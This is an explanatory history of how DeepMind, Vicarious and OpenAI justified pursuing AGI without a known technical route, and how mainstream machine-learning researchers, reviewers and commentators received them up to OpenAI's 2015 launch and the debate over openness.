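# How AI labs justified pursuing AGI without a known route, and how machine-learning researchers received them

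## What the labs set out to build, and what "no known route" meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine able to do practically any intellectual task a human can. In November 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build one. Vicarious, a Californian start-up, started that year with a similar aim. In December 2015 a group of investors and machine-learning researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that expected machines to match human intelligence one day and wanted to be at the front of the field when they did.

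None of these organisations had a known route to AGI, meaning a series of technical steps that experts had good reason to think would lead there. Many machine-learning researchers thought it was too early to pursue AGI, and some thought announcing the goal was irresponsible. Their objections are hard to judge without knowing what the founders meant by AGI and what computers could do at the time.

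### AGI, human-level AI and narrow AI

The AI systems in use in 2010 were narrow, meaning that each did one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. In the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes AGI as a single program that could translate languages, play chess, understand physics papers and manage electricity grids.

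"Human-level AI" is an older phrase for much the same goal. OpenAI (2015) used it in its founding announcement, which does not use the term AGI. But "human-level" refers to a standard of skill and "general" to breadth, and a machine could have a good deal of one without the other. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others. He has proposed measuring a system's generality separately from its intelligence.

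The earliest known definition of AGI is based on usefulness. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud described machines that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He added that such machines need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

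These differences matter because a machine could meet one definition and fail another. Researchers have still not agreed on a definition. Fortune (2026) described a recent attempt in which a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gave each AI model an overall score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored highest of the models they tested, at 57%. On such a scale AGI is a matter of degree, and a machine could score well but still be unable to run Gubrud's factory.

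### Where the term came from

Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland, was writing about arms races. He feared that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would let rival states build up weapons faster than diplomats could respond. He called the thinking machines "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase did not catch on.

The term in use today has a separate origin. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of chapters by researchers whose ambitions went well beyond narrow AI. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, since narrow AI is also real AI in a sense, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't much like it, but he liked the alternatives less. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using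 "strong AI", but that implied that all other AI was weak. The philosopher John Searle had also used that phrase earlier for the claim that a machine behaving as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. TIME likewise reports that Gubrud used the term first, that Legg came up with it independently in 2002, and that Legg and Goertzel then spread it together.

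Goertzel later organised a workshop under the new name in 2006 and a conference series that has run every year since 2008. In Muehlhauser's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he explained why he did not build on the older literature about human-level AI. He thought its writers had tended to tie the goal to their own favoured method, and he preferred "to more cleanly separate the goal from the approach". His conferences were open to logicians, neuroscientists and roboticists.

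The people who popularised the term "AGI" wanted a name for a goal and deliberately left the method open. This was sensible for a small community whose members disagreed about almost everything technical, but it also let people declare AGI as their goal without committing to any method that a sceptical colleague could examine. Legg, who proposed the term, co-founded DeepMind eight years later.

### The labs

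| Lab | Founded | Founders | First funders | Stated purpose at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | November 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Peter Thiel and others, about £2 million | To "solve intelligence", then use it to solve everything else |
| Vicarious | 2010 | D. Scott Phoenix, Dileep George | Founders Fund (Thiel's venture capital firm), Dustin Moskovitz and others | Software that learns and thinks like a person, built on principles taken from the brain |
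| OpenAI | December 2015 | Sam Altman and Elon Musk (co-chairs), Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven other researchers and engineers | Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research, with $1 billion pledged | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | A group of investors led by Jaan Tallinn | Reliable, interpretable and steerable AI systems |

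Hodson puts Thiel's share of DeepMind's first funding at £1.4 million. *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by a member of a Chinese AI lab on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives $2.3 million, roughly the same at the exchange rate of the time, and adds that it bought him nearly half the company. Five years later, OpenAI's backers pledged several hundred times that amount, although the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the pledges in the next few years.

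Two of the entries need qualification. In its announcement, OpenAI described human-level AI as something that would come within reach at an unknown time, and described an institution that should exist when it did. It stated its goal more plainly later, when it had a staff of 60, on an early mission page that gave its mission as "to build safe AGI". Anthropic was founded later, by people who had already watched OpenAI's language models improve as the company made them larger, so they started with much more evidence about which methods worked than anyone had in 2010.

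### What AI systems could do in 2010 and in 2015

AI has gone through several periods that researchers call AI winters, when funding and interest fell sharply after unmet promises. The two best-known began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Huxiu describes DeepMind's founding as coming at another low point, when few people worked on AI and most of those were in universities. That is a fair description of ambitious AI, but less so of machine learning in industry. By 2010 companies were routinely using it to filter spam, rank search results and recommend products.

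Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) dates DeepMind's founding to a time before machines could reliably tell a cat from a dog. A small child does this easily, even when the animal is in an odd position or half hidden. Engineers had tried to write down the visual features that distinguish objects, but the resulting systems failed easily. OpenAI recalled that early researchers had expected solving chess to lead them to the principles of human intelligence. The eventual solution relied on searching through a huge number of moves, which helped little with other problems.

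Deep learning changed this in about five years. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. The network takes in a photograph as pixel values, and each layer transforms the previous layer's output until the last one produces an answer such as "cat". At first the answers are useless. A training procedure compares each answer with the correct one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples. The network ends up with a rule for recognising a cat that nobody wrote and that is spread across the weights.

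Deep learning was already decades old in 2012, when a network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin. Researchers elsewhere quickly adopted the technique. In December 2015 OpenAI listed object recognition, machine translation and speech recognition as problems on which deep learning had given outstanding results.

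DeepMind's early work was far from AGI. In 2013 its researchers published a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It beat human players at Pong, Breakout and Enduro. The researchers used the same learning procedure for every game, which was new and impressive, but they trained a separate network for each one, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The learning method was fairly general, while the networks it produced were narrow. The same was true of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil in October 2015, a result DeepMind announced the following January.

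OpenAI accurately described the AI of 2015 as "impressive but narrow". No system that year could hold a sensible conversation on a topic the user chose, or write a working program from a plain-English description. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017.

### Possible, soon, and known how

A person can believe that AGI is possible while rejecting the claims that it will arrive by a particular date and that someone knows how to build it. People arguing about AGI often conflate these three claims.

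The easiest claim to defend is that AGI is possible. Human brains already perform the full range of intellectual tasks, so if brains are physical systems, AGI is not physically impossible in the way a perpetual-motion machine is. Engineers might still never be able to build it at a tolerable cost.

In 2011 Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He told TIME that he had first reached this estimate years earlier, after reading a book by Kurzweil. Gubrud thought that AGI might come within the first few decades of the century, and he pointed to forecasts that computers would match brains at the same cost within that time. Such forecasts rest on the growth of computing power, so they can suggest when a sufficiently powerful computer will be affordable, but not what program to run on it. OpenAI gave no date and wrote that AI's "surprising history" made prediction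 hard.

The labs claimed to know much less about how to build AGI than their critics sometimes supposed. Hassabis first presented DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference in San Francisco. According to Hodson, he rejected two existing approaches. One was symbolic AI, in which researchers write out the rules of thought by hand; he thought the mind was too subtle for that. The other was to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to studying a computer's transistors to understand Microsoft Excel. He proposed to work at a level between the two and imitate the brain's general methods, such as the way it seems to replay experiences during sleep and learn from them.

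That is a reasonable research direction, but it falls well short of a route. Hodson, who is otherwise respectful of Hassabis, notes that nobody could draw a blueprint for AGI from the neuroscience of the day. Even after AlphaGo had beaten the best human players, Futurism, reporting on Hodson's article, found "no clear roadmap" to the new technology that AGI would require. OpenAI's mission page described the organisation as "discovering and enacting the path" to safe AGI, which implies that it did not yet have one. In Huxiu's account, DeepMind at first favoured reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and Hassabis underrated language models, which then overtook reinforcement learning. If that account is right, even the best-prepared lab of 2010 misjudged which method would lead the field, which is further evidence that the route was not known.

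A lab can defend working on AGI without claiming to know how to build it or when it will be built. Research on Alzheimer's disease is similar. No treatment cures the disease, and no scientist can set out the steps that would produce a cure, but governments and charities still fund the research because a cure may well be possible and would be very valuable. A scientist who promised a cure by 2030, or told patients that the method was already known, would need a different kind of evidence, as would a lab that made such claims about AGI.

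The comparison assumes that the goal is good. Almost everybody wants a cure for Alzheimer's, but OpenAI itself wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do to society "if built or used incorrectly".

### Who the mainstream researchers were

The labs' critics came mostly from mainstream machine learning, which in practice means the researchers who published at a few large annual conferences. These were NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now called NeurIPS), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and the AAAI conference (run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), which covers a wider range of AI.

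Reviewers at these conferences judged most papers by results on defined tasks. An author would take a problem with a shared dataset, such as labelling photographs or translating sentences, and show that a new method made fewer errors than the previous best. Others proved theorems about how well a method could work. Colleagues could check both kinds of work, but they could check very little in a paper proposing a path to AGI, since there was no agreed test for AGI or for partial progress towards it. A writer who went to NIPS in Long Beach in 2017 for the London Review of Books found a mood of "remorselessly practical problem-solving", with occasional bursts of euphoria about recent progress. This is one visitor's impression, from two years after OpenAI's launch, but it fits how the conferences chose papers.

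The labs were part of the machine-learning research community. OpenAI's research director, Sutskever, was one of the two students behind the 2012 ImageNet result. Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic in deep learning, was among OpenAI's first advisers, and on its mission page OpenAI promised to publish at the top machine-learning conferences. Goertzel's AGI conferences were separate and much smaller. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to recruit from NIPS and be respected there, but NIPS reviewers had no way to assess the goal they had named.

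## Why naming AGI as a goal could cost a researcher standing before 2015

No university or journal banned research on AGI. Shane Legg began a doctorate in 2003 at an AI institute in Lugano and, as TIME reports, called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". But researchers can discourage a goal without banning it, through their ordinary decisions about papers, jobs and colleagues.

### How a field discourages a goal

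The first obstacle was peer review, because a general system was likely to do badly when reviewers compared its results on a shared task with the previous best. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, had been building a general-purpose reasoning system since the 1990s. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2006), a paper for an AAAI symposium, he conceded that the most efficient solution to a problem is almost always designed for that problem. A program that could learn many tasks would therefore usually score below a specialist program on each one, and a table of results would show only those lower scores. Wang wanted to measure how far and how fast a system's abilities changed with experience, but reviewers had no standard way to score that.

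At the time, hiring committees and grant panels looked at publications. A doctoral student in 2008 who made speech recognition slightly more accurate each year might finish with four conference papers. An equally able student who spent the same years on a program meant to learn anything might finish with one workshop paper and a program that did several things badly. A committee would probably hire the first student, even if every member privately hoped to see AGI. The second student's supervisor would notice and advise the next student to choose a smaller problem.

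Researchers also had their reputations to protect. Many blamed the AI winters on broken promises, and some, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, warned that hype could do the same damage again. This gave researchers a reason to avoid anyone who seemed to promise too much. In a remark that the programmer Ciro Santilli reproduces on his website, Nils Nilsson, who had worked in AI since the 1960s, reports colleagues saying that critics used to mock AI for its "flossiness" and that, after so much solid progress, the field should not risk its respectability. He thought this caution had led people to build aids to human thought instead of machines that could match it.

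Few researchers publish their bad reviews, so direct evidence about peer review is scarce, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, has posted a review of his paper *Achieving Artificial Intelligence through Building Robots*. In the 1980s he wanted to reach intelligence by starting with simple robots that reacted to their surroundings. He recalls that reviewers were "more brutal" about his papers on the ideas behind this approach than about his technical work. They may have disliked his method more than his ambition, since he was telling most of his colleagues that their approach was wrong. He also had working robots to show, and he went on to direct MIT's AI laboratory. Such reviews would have done more harm to the career of a researcher who had only the ambition.

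### What Legg remembered and what people wrote at the time

Legg gave the best-known description of AGI's reputation in these years when he said that the whole notion had been "lunatic fringe". The remark appears to come from *The road to AGI*, a February 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*. According to a transcript of excerpts from the podcast, Legg was talking about the period ten to twelve years earlier. He said that people in the field had several times rolled their eyes and walked away when he raised the subject, and that some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind. The podcast's presenter, Hannah Fry, repeated the phrase when he returned as a guest in December 2025.

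Legg, a founder, was recalling these events about a decade later on his company's podcast. Founders of successful companies have a motive to remember more scorn than they faced, because it makes their success more impressive. His account is plausible, but it cannot show how common the eye-rolling was.

He has also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought he was "pretty crazy", though he told TIME they were reacting to his forecast for 2028. A researcher could think the date absurd and still consider the goal worth pursuing.

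Documents from the time describe neglect more than ridicule. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the field its name, wrote that AGI work had so far kept "a very low profile" among scientists. Wang observed in 2006 that many people had given up on a thinking machine as unrealistic, and that many saw the move to smaller, more manageable problems as a sign that the field had matured. In a talk printed in a futurist journal, Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference now wanted to discuss human-level intelligence. He called this progress, because five years earlier the mainstream conferences had held no workshops on the subject.

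Wang and Goertzel also listed the objections they commonly met and answered them in print in 2007. Wang repeats the list in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he has kept up to date since then. Some critics thought AGI was impossible, or that general intelligence did not exist. Others thought it was too early to work on AGI, that AGI was nothing but hype, or that ordinary AI research already included it. These objections do not fit together well, since it could hardly be too early to work on AGI if AI research already included it.

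These writers all wanted more AGI research, so they too had a reason to stress how little there was. But they wrote before anyone knew that AGI companies would become rich and famous, so their accounts are more reliable than those the founders give now.

### Nilsson's case for human-level AI

Some leading figures in the field also defended the goal. Nilsson had helped build Shakey, one of the first robots able to plan its own actions, and had chaired Stanford's computer science department and served as president of AAAI. In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, published in AAAI's magazine, he argued that researchers should aim for machines able to do most of the work that people do for pay.

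He proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing a judge in conversation that it is human. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal that AI programs should have to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The score would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Unlike the Turing test, this gave researchers a scale on which they could make partial progress.

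Engineers could raise the score on this test by writing a separate narrow program for each job, which would automate a lot of work without producing general intelligence. To avoid this, Nilsson proposed building a single system with basic abilities and then teaching it different jobs, as people teach a child. Wang favoured the same approach and traced it to Alan Turing in 1950. When an interviewer later asked Nilsson to forecast human-level AI, he rephrased the question in terms of AI that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and gave a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2050.

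The same issue of the magazine carried a more cautious article by the AI researcher Paul Cohen, *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (2005). Cohen wanted tests that would help researchers make progress. He liked the idea that a single test could stand in for a wide range of abilities, but said nobody in AI claimed to be able to cover that range. He neither mocked the goal nor supported pursuing it directly, and many of his colleagues may well have thought the same.

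Nilsson had been making this case for years. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995) he described how AI had moved from general problem-solvers to highly specialised programs, and claimed that the field was about to return to general systems. Ten years later he was still urging it to do so. In another essay, *Routes to the Summit*, he compared human-level AI to an unconquered peak. He also taught the subject at Stanford, where he gave a lecture called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* in April 2008.

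None of this seems to have harmed him. But he was over 70 in 2005, and the other prominent scientists who shared his complaint, such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, had founded the field. They no longer needed a reviewer's approval to get a job. Their freedom to defend human-level AI is therefore weak evidence of how doing so would have affected a doctoral student's career.

### The AGI workshop and conferences

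Less secure researchers could meet elsewhere. The first AGI workshop was held in Washington DC on 20 and 21 May 2006, according to the bibliographic record of its proceedings, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Wang says around 40 people attended. Academics and industrial researchers, including Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM, met futurists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about how to make a superhuman machine friendly to people.

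Goertzel was surprised by how little the two groups differed. He said many of the academics were more interested in general intelligence and superhuman AI than "they commonly liked to admit" among their colleagues. This is the best evidence from the time that researchers kept such interests to themselves, though it is one organiser's impression of people who had chosen to come to an AGI workshop.

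The first full AGI conference, AGI-08, ran at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. On the AGI Conference's website, *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08)*, the organisers described AGI as the "original and ultimate goal of AI" and said they were working in cooperation with AAAI. AAAI, the leading American AI society, is unlikely to have cooperated with a conference on a subject it considered disreputable.

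According to Wang, the group held separate conferences, and then started a journal in 2009, because mainstream AI did not widely accept its view of intelligence as a single whole. AAAI's help is compatible with this explanation, since a society can support a small meeting with very few resources while reviewers for its main conference keep rejecting the group's papers.

The new conferences gave AGI researchers somewhere to publish but probably did little for their careers. A hiring committee that judged candidates by their NIPS and ICML papers had no reason to give much weight to a paper from AGI-08. The futurists' presence also gave sceptics a reason to stay away.

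### Boundary work

The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, noted that philosophers have never agreed on what makes an activity scientific, although journal editors and funding agencies decide such cases every day. He used "boundary-work" to mean publicly crediting science with selected characteristics in order to place some other activity outside it. The characteristics depend on the activity being excluded. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as empirical when he contrasted it with religion, and as theoretical when he contrasted it with engineering.

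Gieryn's closest case to AGI is phrenology, whose followers claimed to read character from bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists objected that the phrenologist George Combe and his allies had religious and political ambitions, held theories too vague to refute, and appealed to the public rather than to experts. The anatomists won. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, the city's School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section. Physiologists still took up some phrenological ideas, but did not accept the phrenologists as scientists.

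Critics could make similar complaints about AGI. Its advocates mixed with futurists who expected machines to transform human existence, and no agreed test could show that the advocates had failed. Some of them also took their case to investors and the public before convincing their peers.

But the consequences were much milder. Legg got his doctorate, published a mathematical measure of machine intelligence with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, and then got a research post at University College London. AAAI cooperated with the AGI conference, and its magazine published Nilsson's argument for human-level AI.

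AI researchers also differed from Edinburgh's anatomists, who had never practised phrenology themselves. Brooks (2018) believes that the goal of human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years, and that the field fell short because the goal is very hard. If he is right, most of AGI's critics had once shared the ambition and had learned to keep it out of their papers.

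Gieryn's boundary work is a form of public argument, but Legg and Goertzel mostly describe silence, such as a colleague walking away or a professor hiding an interest. Ordinary incentives in publishing and hiring explain that silence well enough. His idea better fits the public warnings about hype, which gave outsiders guidance on which claims to regard as serious science.

Even where the idea fits, it does not show who was right. Edinburgh's anatomists were protecting their own positions, but they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. A reviewer in 2008 who said it was too early to work on AGI may have been defending a narrow idea of good research, but nobody could have shown that reviewer a method likely to work.

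### DeepMind before and after the Atari results

Demis Hassabis announced his goal to a sympathetic audience at the 2010 Singularity Summit. Hodson describes him stalling at the podium just before he said "AGI", as though he had only then realised what he was admitting to, but he may have paused for other reasons. His choice of event is more informative. Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience and could have spoken at a scientific meeting, but the summit attracted wealthy people interested in ambitious technology. Peter Thiel, who had helped to found the summit, became DeepMind's first large investor. Hassabis has said in later interviews that he went partly to meet Thiel and caught his interest by talking about chess. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested in DeepMind.

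None of these investors needed a conference reviewer's approval. But DeepMind's private funding does not prove that academics had rejected it. Hassabis wanted dozens of people to work on one programme for years, and research grants seldom pay for that, whatever the goal.

DeepMind's researchers presented their Atari system at a NIPS workshop in December 2013. They tested it on seven games for which other groups had published scores, and the system beat the earlier methods on six. Reviewers knew how to judge a result like this and could admire it without having an opinion about AGI. Several members of the team had trained with Hinton or LeCun, so DeepMind had hired from mainstream deep learning before it had much to show in public.

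Google bought the company the following month. It had about 60 employees and no significant product, and press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to more than $600 million. A price of $500 million would work out to more than $8 million per employee, several times the usual rate when a larger company buys a start-up mainly for its engineers.

The Atari results and Google's purchase of DeepMind came too close together for anyone to separate their effects by comparing opinion before and after each. They were also connected, because a demonstration of the Atari program had impressed Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, and the price partly reflected the results.

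The price Google paid for DeepMind and the Atari paper probably affected researchers in different ways. The price showed that DeepMind could now offer high salaries and a great deal of computing power, but it was not evidence that a learning method worked. That evidence came from the Atari paper, a longer version in *Nature* in 2015 that covered 49 games, and then AlphaGo. Legg recalls that fewer people rolled their eyes every year. If he is right, opinion changed gradually as results accumulated, rather than suddenly in January 2014.

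DeepMind won respect mainly by doing well at what the field already rewarded, and its founders' predictions gained much less respect than the company did. TIME reports that Hinton and Bengio dismissed Legg's forecast until 2023, nine years after the purchase. A researcher could respect DeepMind's papers, or even work there, and still think AGI was far off.

### Vicarious

Vicarious had funding but lacked published papers. Its co-founder Dileep George had worked for Jeff Hawkins, who started a company in 2005 to build human-level AI based on neuroscience. The computer scientist Peter Kassan pointed out in the magazine *Skeptic* that newspapers across the United States covered that launch because Hawkins had invented the PalmPilot, a popular pocket computer, and not because of any progress in AI.

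In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. The company claimed that the software recognised at least 90% of the characters, but published no paper describing the method. Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, was unimpressed and said he saw such claims every few months. In March 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, Musk, the actor Ashton Kutcher and others invested $40 million in the company.

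In both the CAPTCHA demonstration and DeepMind's, a machine met a challenge that other people had devised and that anyone could understand. But DeepMind's researchers had described their method and compared their scores with those of earlier systems, so other groups could check the work and build on it. Researchers at Vicarious did not publish a full account of their method until 2017, when their paper in *Science* reported that the system solved about two thirds of the puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a widely used version.

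DeepMind and Vicarious are only two companies, and the sums involved were very different. Google also had leading machine-learning researchers to advise it on DeepMind, so other researchers could learn more from its purchase than from an actor's investment in Vicarious. Still, if money alone were enough to earn standing, Vicarious should have become a respected laboratory in 2014, but there is little sign that its critics thought better of it before they could read how its system worked.

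## How researchers reacted to OpenAI's launch, and how its founders remember it

OpenAI launched on Friday 11 December 2015, while many of the researchers it wanted to hire were in Montreal for NIPS. Several people in the field wrote about it within days, and most were pleased, though they wondered where it would get its data and why it relied so heavily on deep learning. OpenAI's co-chair Sam Altman has since told interviewers that the field mocked it.

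Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The researchers wrote at the time, but they may have held back because they were using their own names and writing about people they would keep meeting at conferences. Altman spoke freely, though he was looking back years later, as a successful founder.

### What machine-learning researchers published

General AI was already a topic of conversation at NIPS that week. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, described a crowded conference, with almost 4,000 people and about 400 papers. She belonged to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, and had helped organise a NIPS symposium on machine learning's effects on society. One of its three panels discussed when general AI might arrive. The symposium's speakers included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Andrew Ng of the Chinese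 search company Baidu, and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

Ng was known for saying that worrying about general AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though in Montreal he used Alpha Centauri instead. He argued that nobody could forecast anything more than five years ahead. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that in that case nobody could rule out general AI within 20 years. LeCun compared the remaining work to a journey through mountains in fog, where a traveller can see some of the peaks but not how many others lie behind them. Neither man thought general AI was close, but both were willing to discuss it in front of a NIPS audience, which was probably easier than announcing a plan to build it.

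Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning and general chair of the conference, wrote an opinion piece for the Guardian titled *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*. He called OpenAI's plan to publish code and papers "admirable", said the wider community was already excited, and thought its first appointments were of the highest quality. He did not object to its goal, but he was concerned about its lack of data. He compared a learning algorithm to a recipe, which makes no cake without ingredients and an oven. Google and Facebook could give away their algorithms, he argued, because their real advantage was the information they held about their users, and OpenAI had no such supply. Lawrence, who had founded an open-data project the year before, thought an infrastructure for sharing data might be much harder to create than one for sharing code.

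Sébastien Bubeck, a theorist at Microsoft Research, was both more enthusiastic and more critical. In *On the spirit of NIPS 2015 and OpenAI* (2015), a blog post he wrote on returning from Montreal, he called the launch "absolutely wonderful news" and felt he was watching history. He compared the $1 billion pledge with the $100 million for the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics and the $60 million for the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. He expected a great deal of OpenAI because both institutes had achieved so much with a tenth of the money or less.

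He worried that all the founding members, ten by his count, worked on deep learning. That was not quite right, since Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had come from the payments company Stripe and called himself a relative newcomer to the subject, but the research team was largely made up of deep-learning specialists. Bubeck estimated that only about 10% of that year's NIPS papers were on deep learning, so much of the conference would have seen OpenAI as a very large bet on one part of the field.

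Bubeck wrote that it seemed "insane" to think the current understanding of deep networks would be enough for "even very weak forms of AI". Engineers could train a network for one task, such as dividing an image into its parts, but nobody had a mathematical theory of how systems for different tasks could help each other learn. They had only rough tricks, such as starting training on a new task from the weights learned on an old one. He thought deep-learning specialists were well placed to make practical progress but poorly placed to find the missing theory, and he urged OpenAI to diversify. He also begged its researchers not to spend time solving Go with deep networks. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but DeepMind had not yet announced it.

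Bubeck used the word "insane" for the belief that existing knowledge would suffice, and he wanted OpenAI to pursue AI by more than one route. His later career suggests that he became more optimistic about deep learning. In March 2023 he was the lead author of the Microsoft paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete version of AGI. He left Microsoft for OpenAI in 2024.

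OpenAI built GPT-4, a deep network, without the theory Bubeck had asked for. It first trained the network on a huge amount of text and then adjusted the weights for other purposes, a method close to the trick he had mentioned in passing. Microsoft had by then invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so he and his co-authors were hardly neutral judges of GPT-4. But he had publicly expressed doubts in 2015, and his view became much more favourable after he worked with the system.

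At least one prominent researcher, John Langford, was himself writing about how to build a human-level AI. Langford was general chair of ICML in 2016, and his blog post *Learning to avoid not making an AI* is probably from early that year. In it he estimated that the brain performs at most 10^17 operations a second, based on 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and 100 signals a second. Existing systems could reach that figure, and he suspected that the true requirement was far lower, perhaps low enough for a single graphics processor running at 10^13 operations a second. He concluded that the remaining difficulty was almost surely in the software.

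Langford did not claim to know what software to write, but he warned against building what he called facsimiles, systems that engineers design by hand to produce the desired behavior. In vision and speech, such systems had led at first, but systems that learned had later overtaken them. He thought a facsimile might even pass the Turing test and still be unable to discover a new concept.

A few weeks before, in his notes on NIPS, Langford had listed OpenAI's launch as a notable event. He asked what it would do better than the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds much basic research and has a roughly similar aim, and said he could think of many possibilities. It was a fair question to ask about a billion dollars, and he does not seem to have meant it as a sneer. Like Nilsson, Langford had a secure position, but he was also running one of the field's main conferences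 at the time, so it is hard to believe that human-level AI was an unmentionable subject.

The press was cautious too. In *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, MIT Technology Review wrote that deep learning had greatly improved image and speech recognition, but that "toddler-like" intelligence would probably need much more. Its reporter had spent the week at NIPS and thought the technical papers gave little reason to fear for humanity.

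The blog Nuit Blanche collected other posts about the launch, including David J. Klein's *OpenAI: Some thoughts, mostly questions* and *OpenAI* by Ben Goertzel, the organiser of the AGI conferences. Goertzel called the lab "super-impressive" and assumed that it had "a medium-term goal of AGI". He regretted only that its first advisers leaned so strongly towards deep learning. He had a reason to be generous, since he hoped that OpenAI might one day fund OpenCog, his own open-source AGI project.

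OpenAI's staff addressed several of these doubts in a public Q&A on Reddit in January 2016. Futurism published a selection. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, said that a small team needed people with similar backgrounds, and that OpenAI would take up another technique if one looked more promising. Wojciech Zaremba said that most of the work would use public datasets. He thought proprietary data mattered more to a company that needed a strong result quickly than to a researcher trying to improve a model.

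Andrej Karpathy, another founding member, was asked to imagine that a genie had given him a processor from the distant future, and said he wouldn't know what to do with it right away. Even with thousands of robots gathering data for him, he would lack the software to run on them and a clear objective for it. "We're quite far," he said. Sutskever said the hardest problem in the field was to "build AI", and that nobody could work on it directly. Bubeck disagreed with OpenAI's researchers about who was likely to make the next advance, but hardly at all about how much anyone understood in 2015.

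Karpathy also thought useful data would have to be in a very specific, processed form, "not just out there on the internet somewhere". OpenAI's later language models learned mostly from text from the internet, so neither he nor Lawrence foresaw where the data would come from.

### Objections to openness

The harshest public criticism in December came from people who expected AGI and were afraid of it. Six days after the launch, a psychiatrist writing as Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He objected to OpenAI's plan to give its discoveries to everyone, but did not dispute that machines would overtake people.

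Alexander imagined a race between a Dr Good, who tests a powerful AI for as long as safety requires, and a Dr Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr Amoral is already faster because he skips the testing. If Dr Good publishes his methods, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr Good is still testing. Alexander accepted that openness would be a good policy if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, since it would stop any one company from gaining too much power. He thought openness would be disastrous if AI was hard to control and advanced quickly from animal level to far beyond human level. He did not think OpenAI's founders had adequately explained why concentrated power was the greater danger.

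This argument soon reached the founders privately. Internal Tech Emails, which publishes technology industry correspondence, has reproduced a message sent to Musk around the start of January 2016, signed "Demis" and apparently from DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The writer linked to Alexander's post and called OpenAI's approach "actually very dangerous". He was running a competing lab, but his objection to publication was substantial. He did not suggest that the goal was foolish or the staff incompetent.

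OpenAI's researchers had never intended to publish everything. On Reddit, Sutskever said that if they discovered something that made malicious systems easy to build, they would be extremely thoughtful about how to distribute it, and Brockman said that if safety and openness conflicted irreconcilably, safety would come first. Krakovna quotes one of the lab's researchers saying much the same in an interview and conceding that the name OpenAI was in this sense "a misnomer". Sutskever went further in a private message to Musk, which OpenAI later released, writing that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

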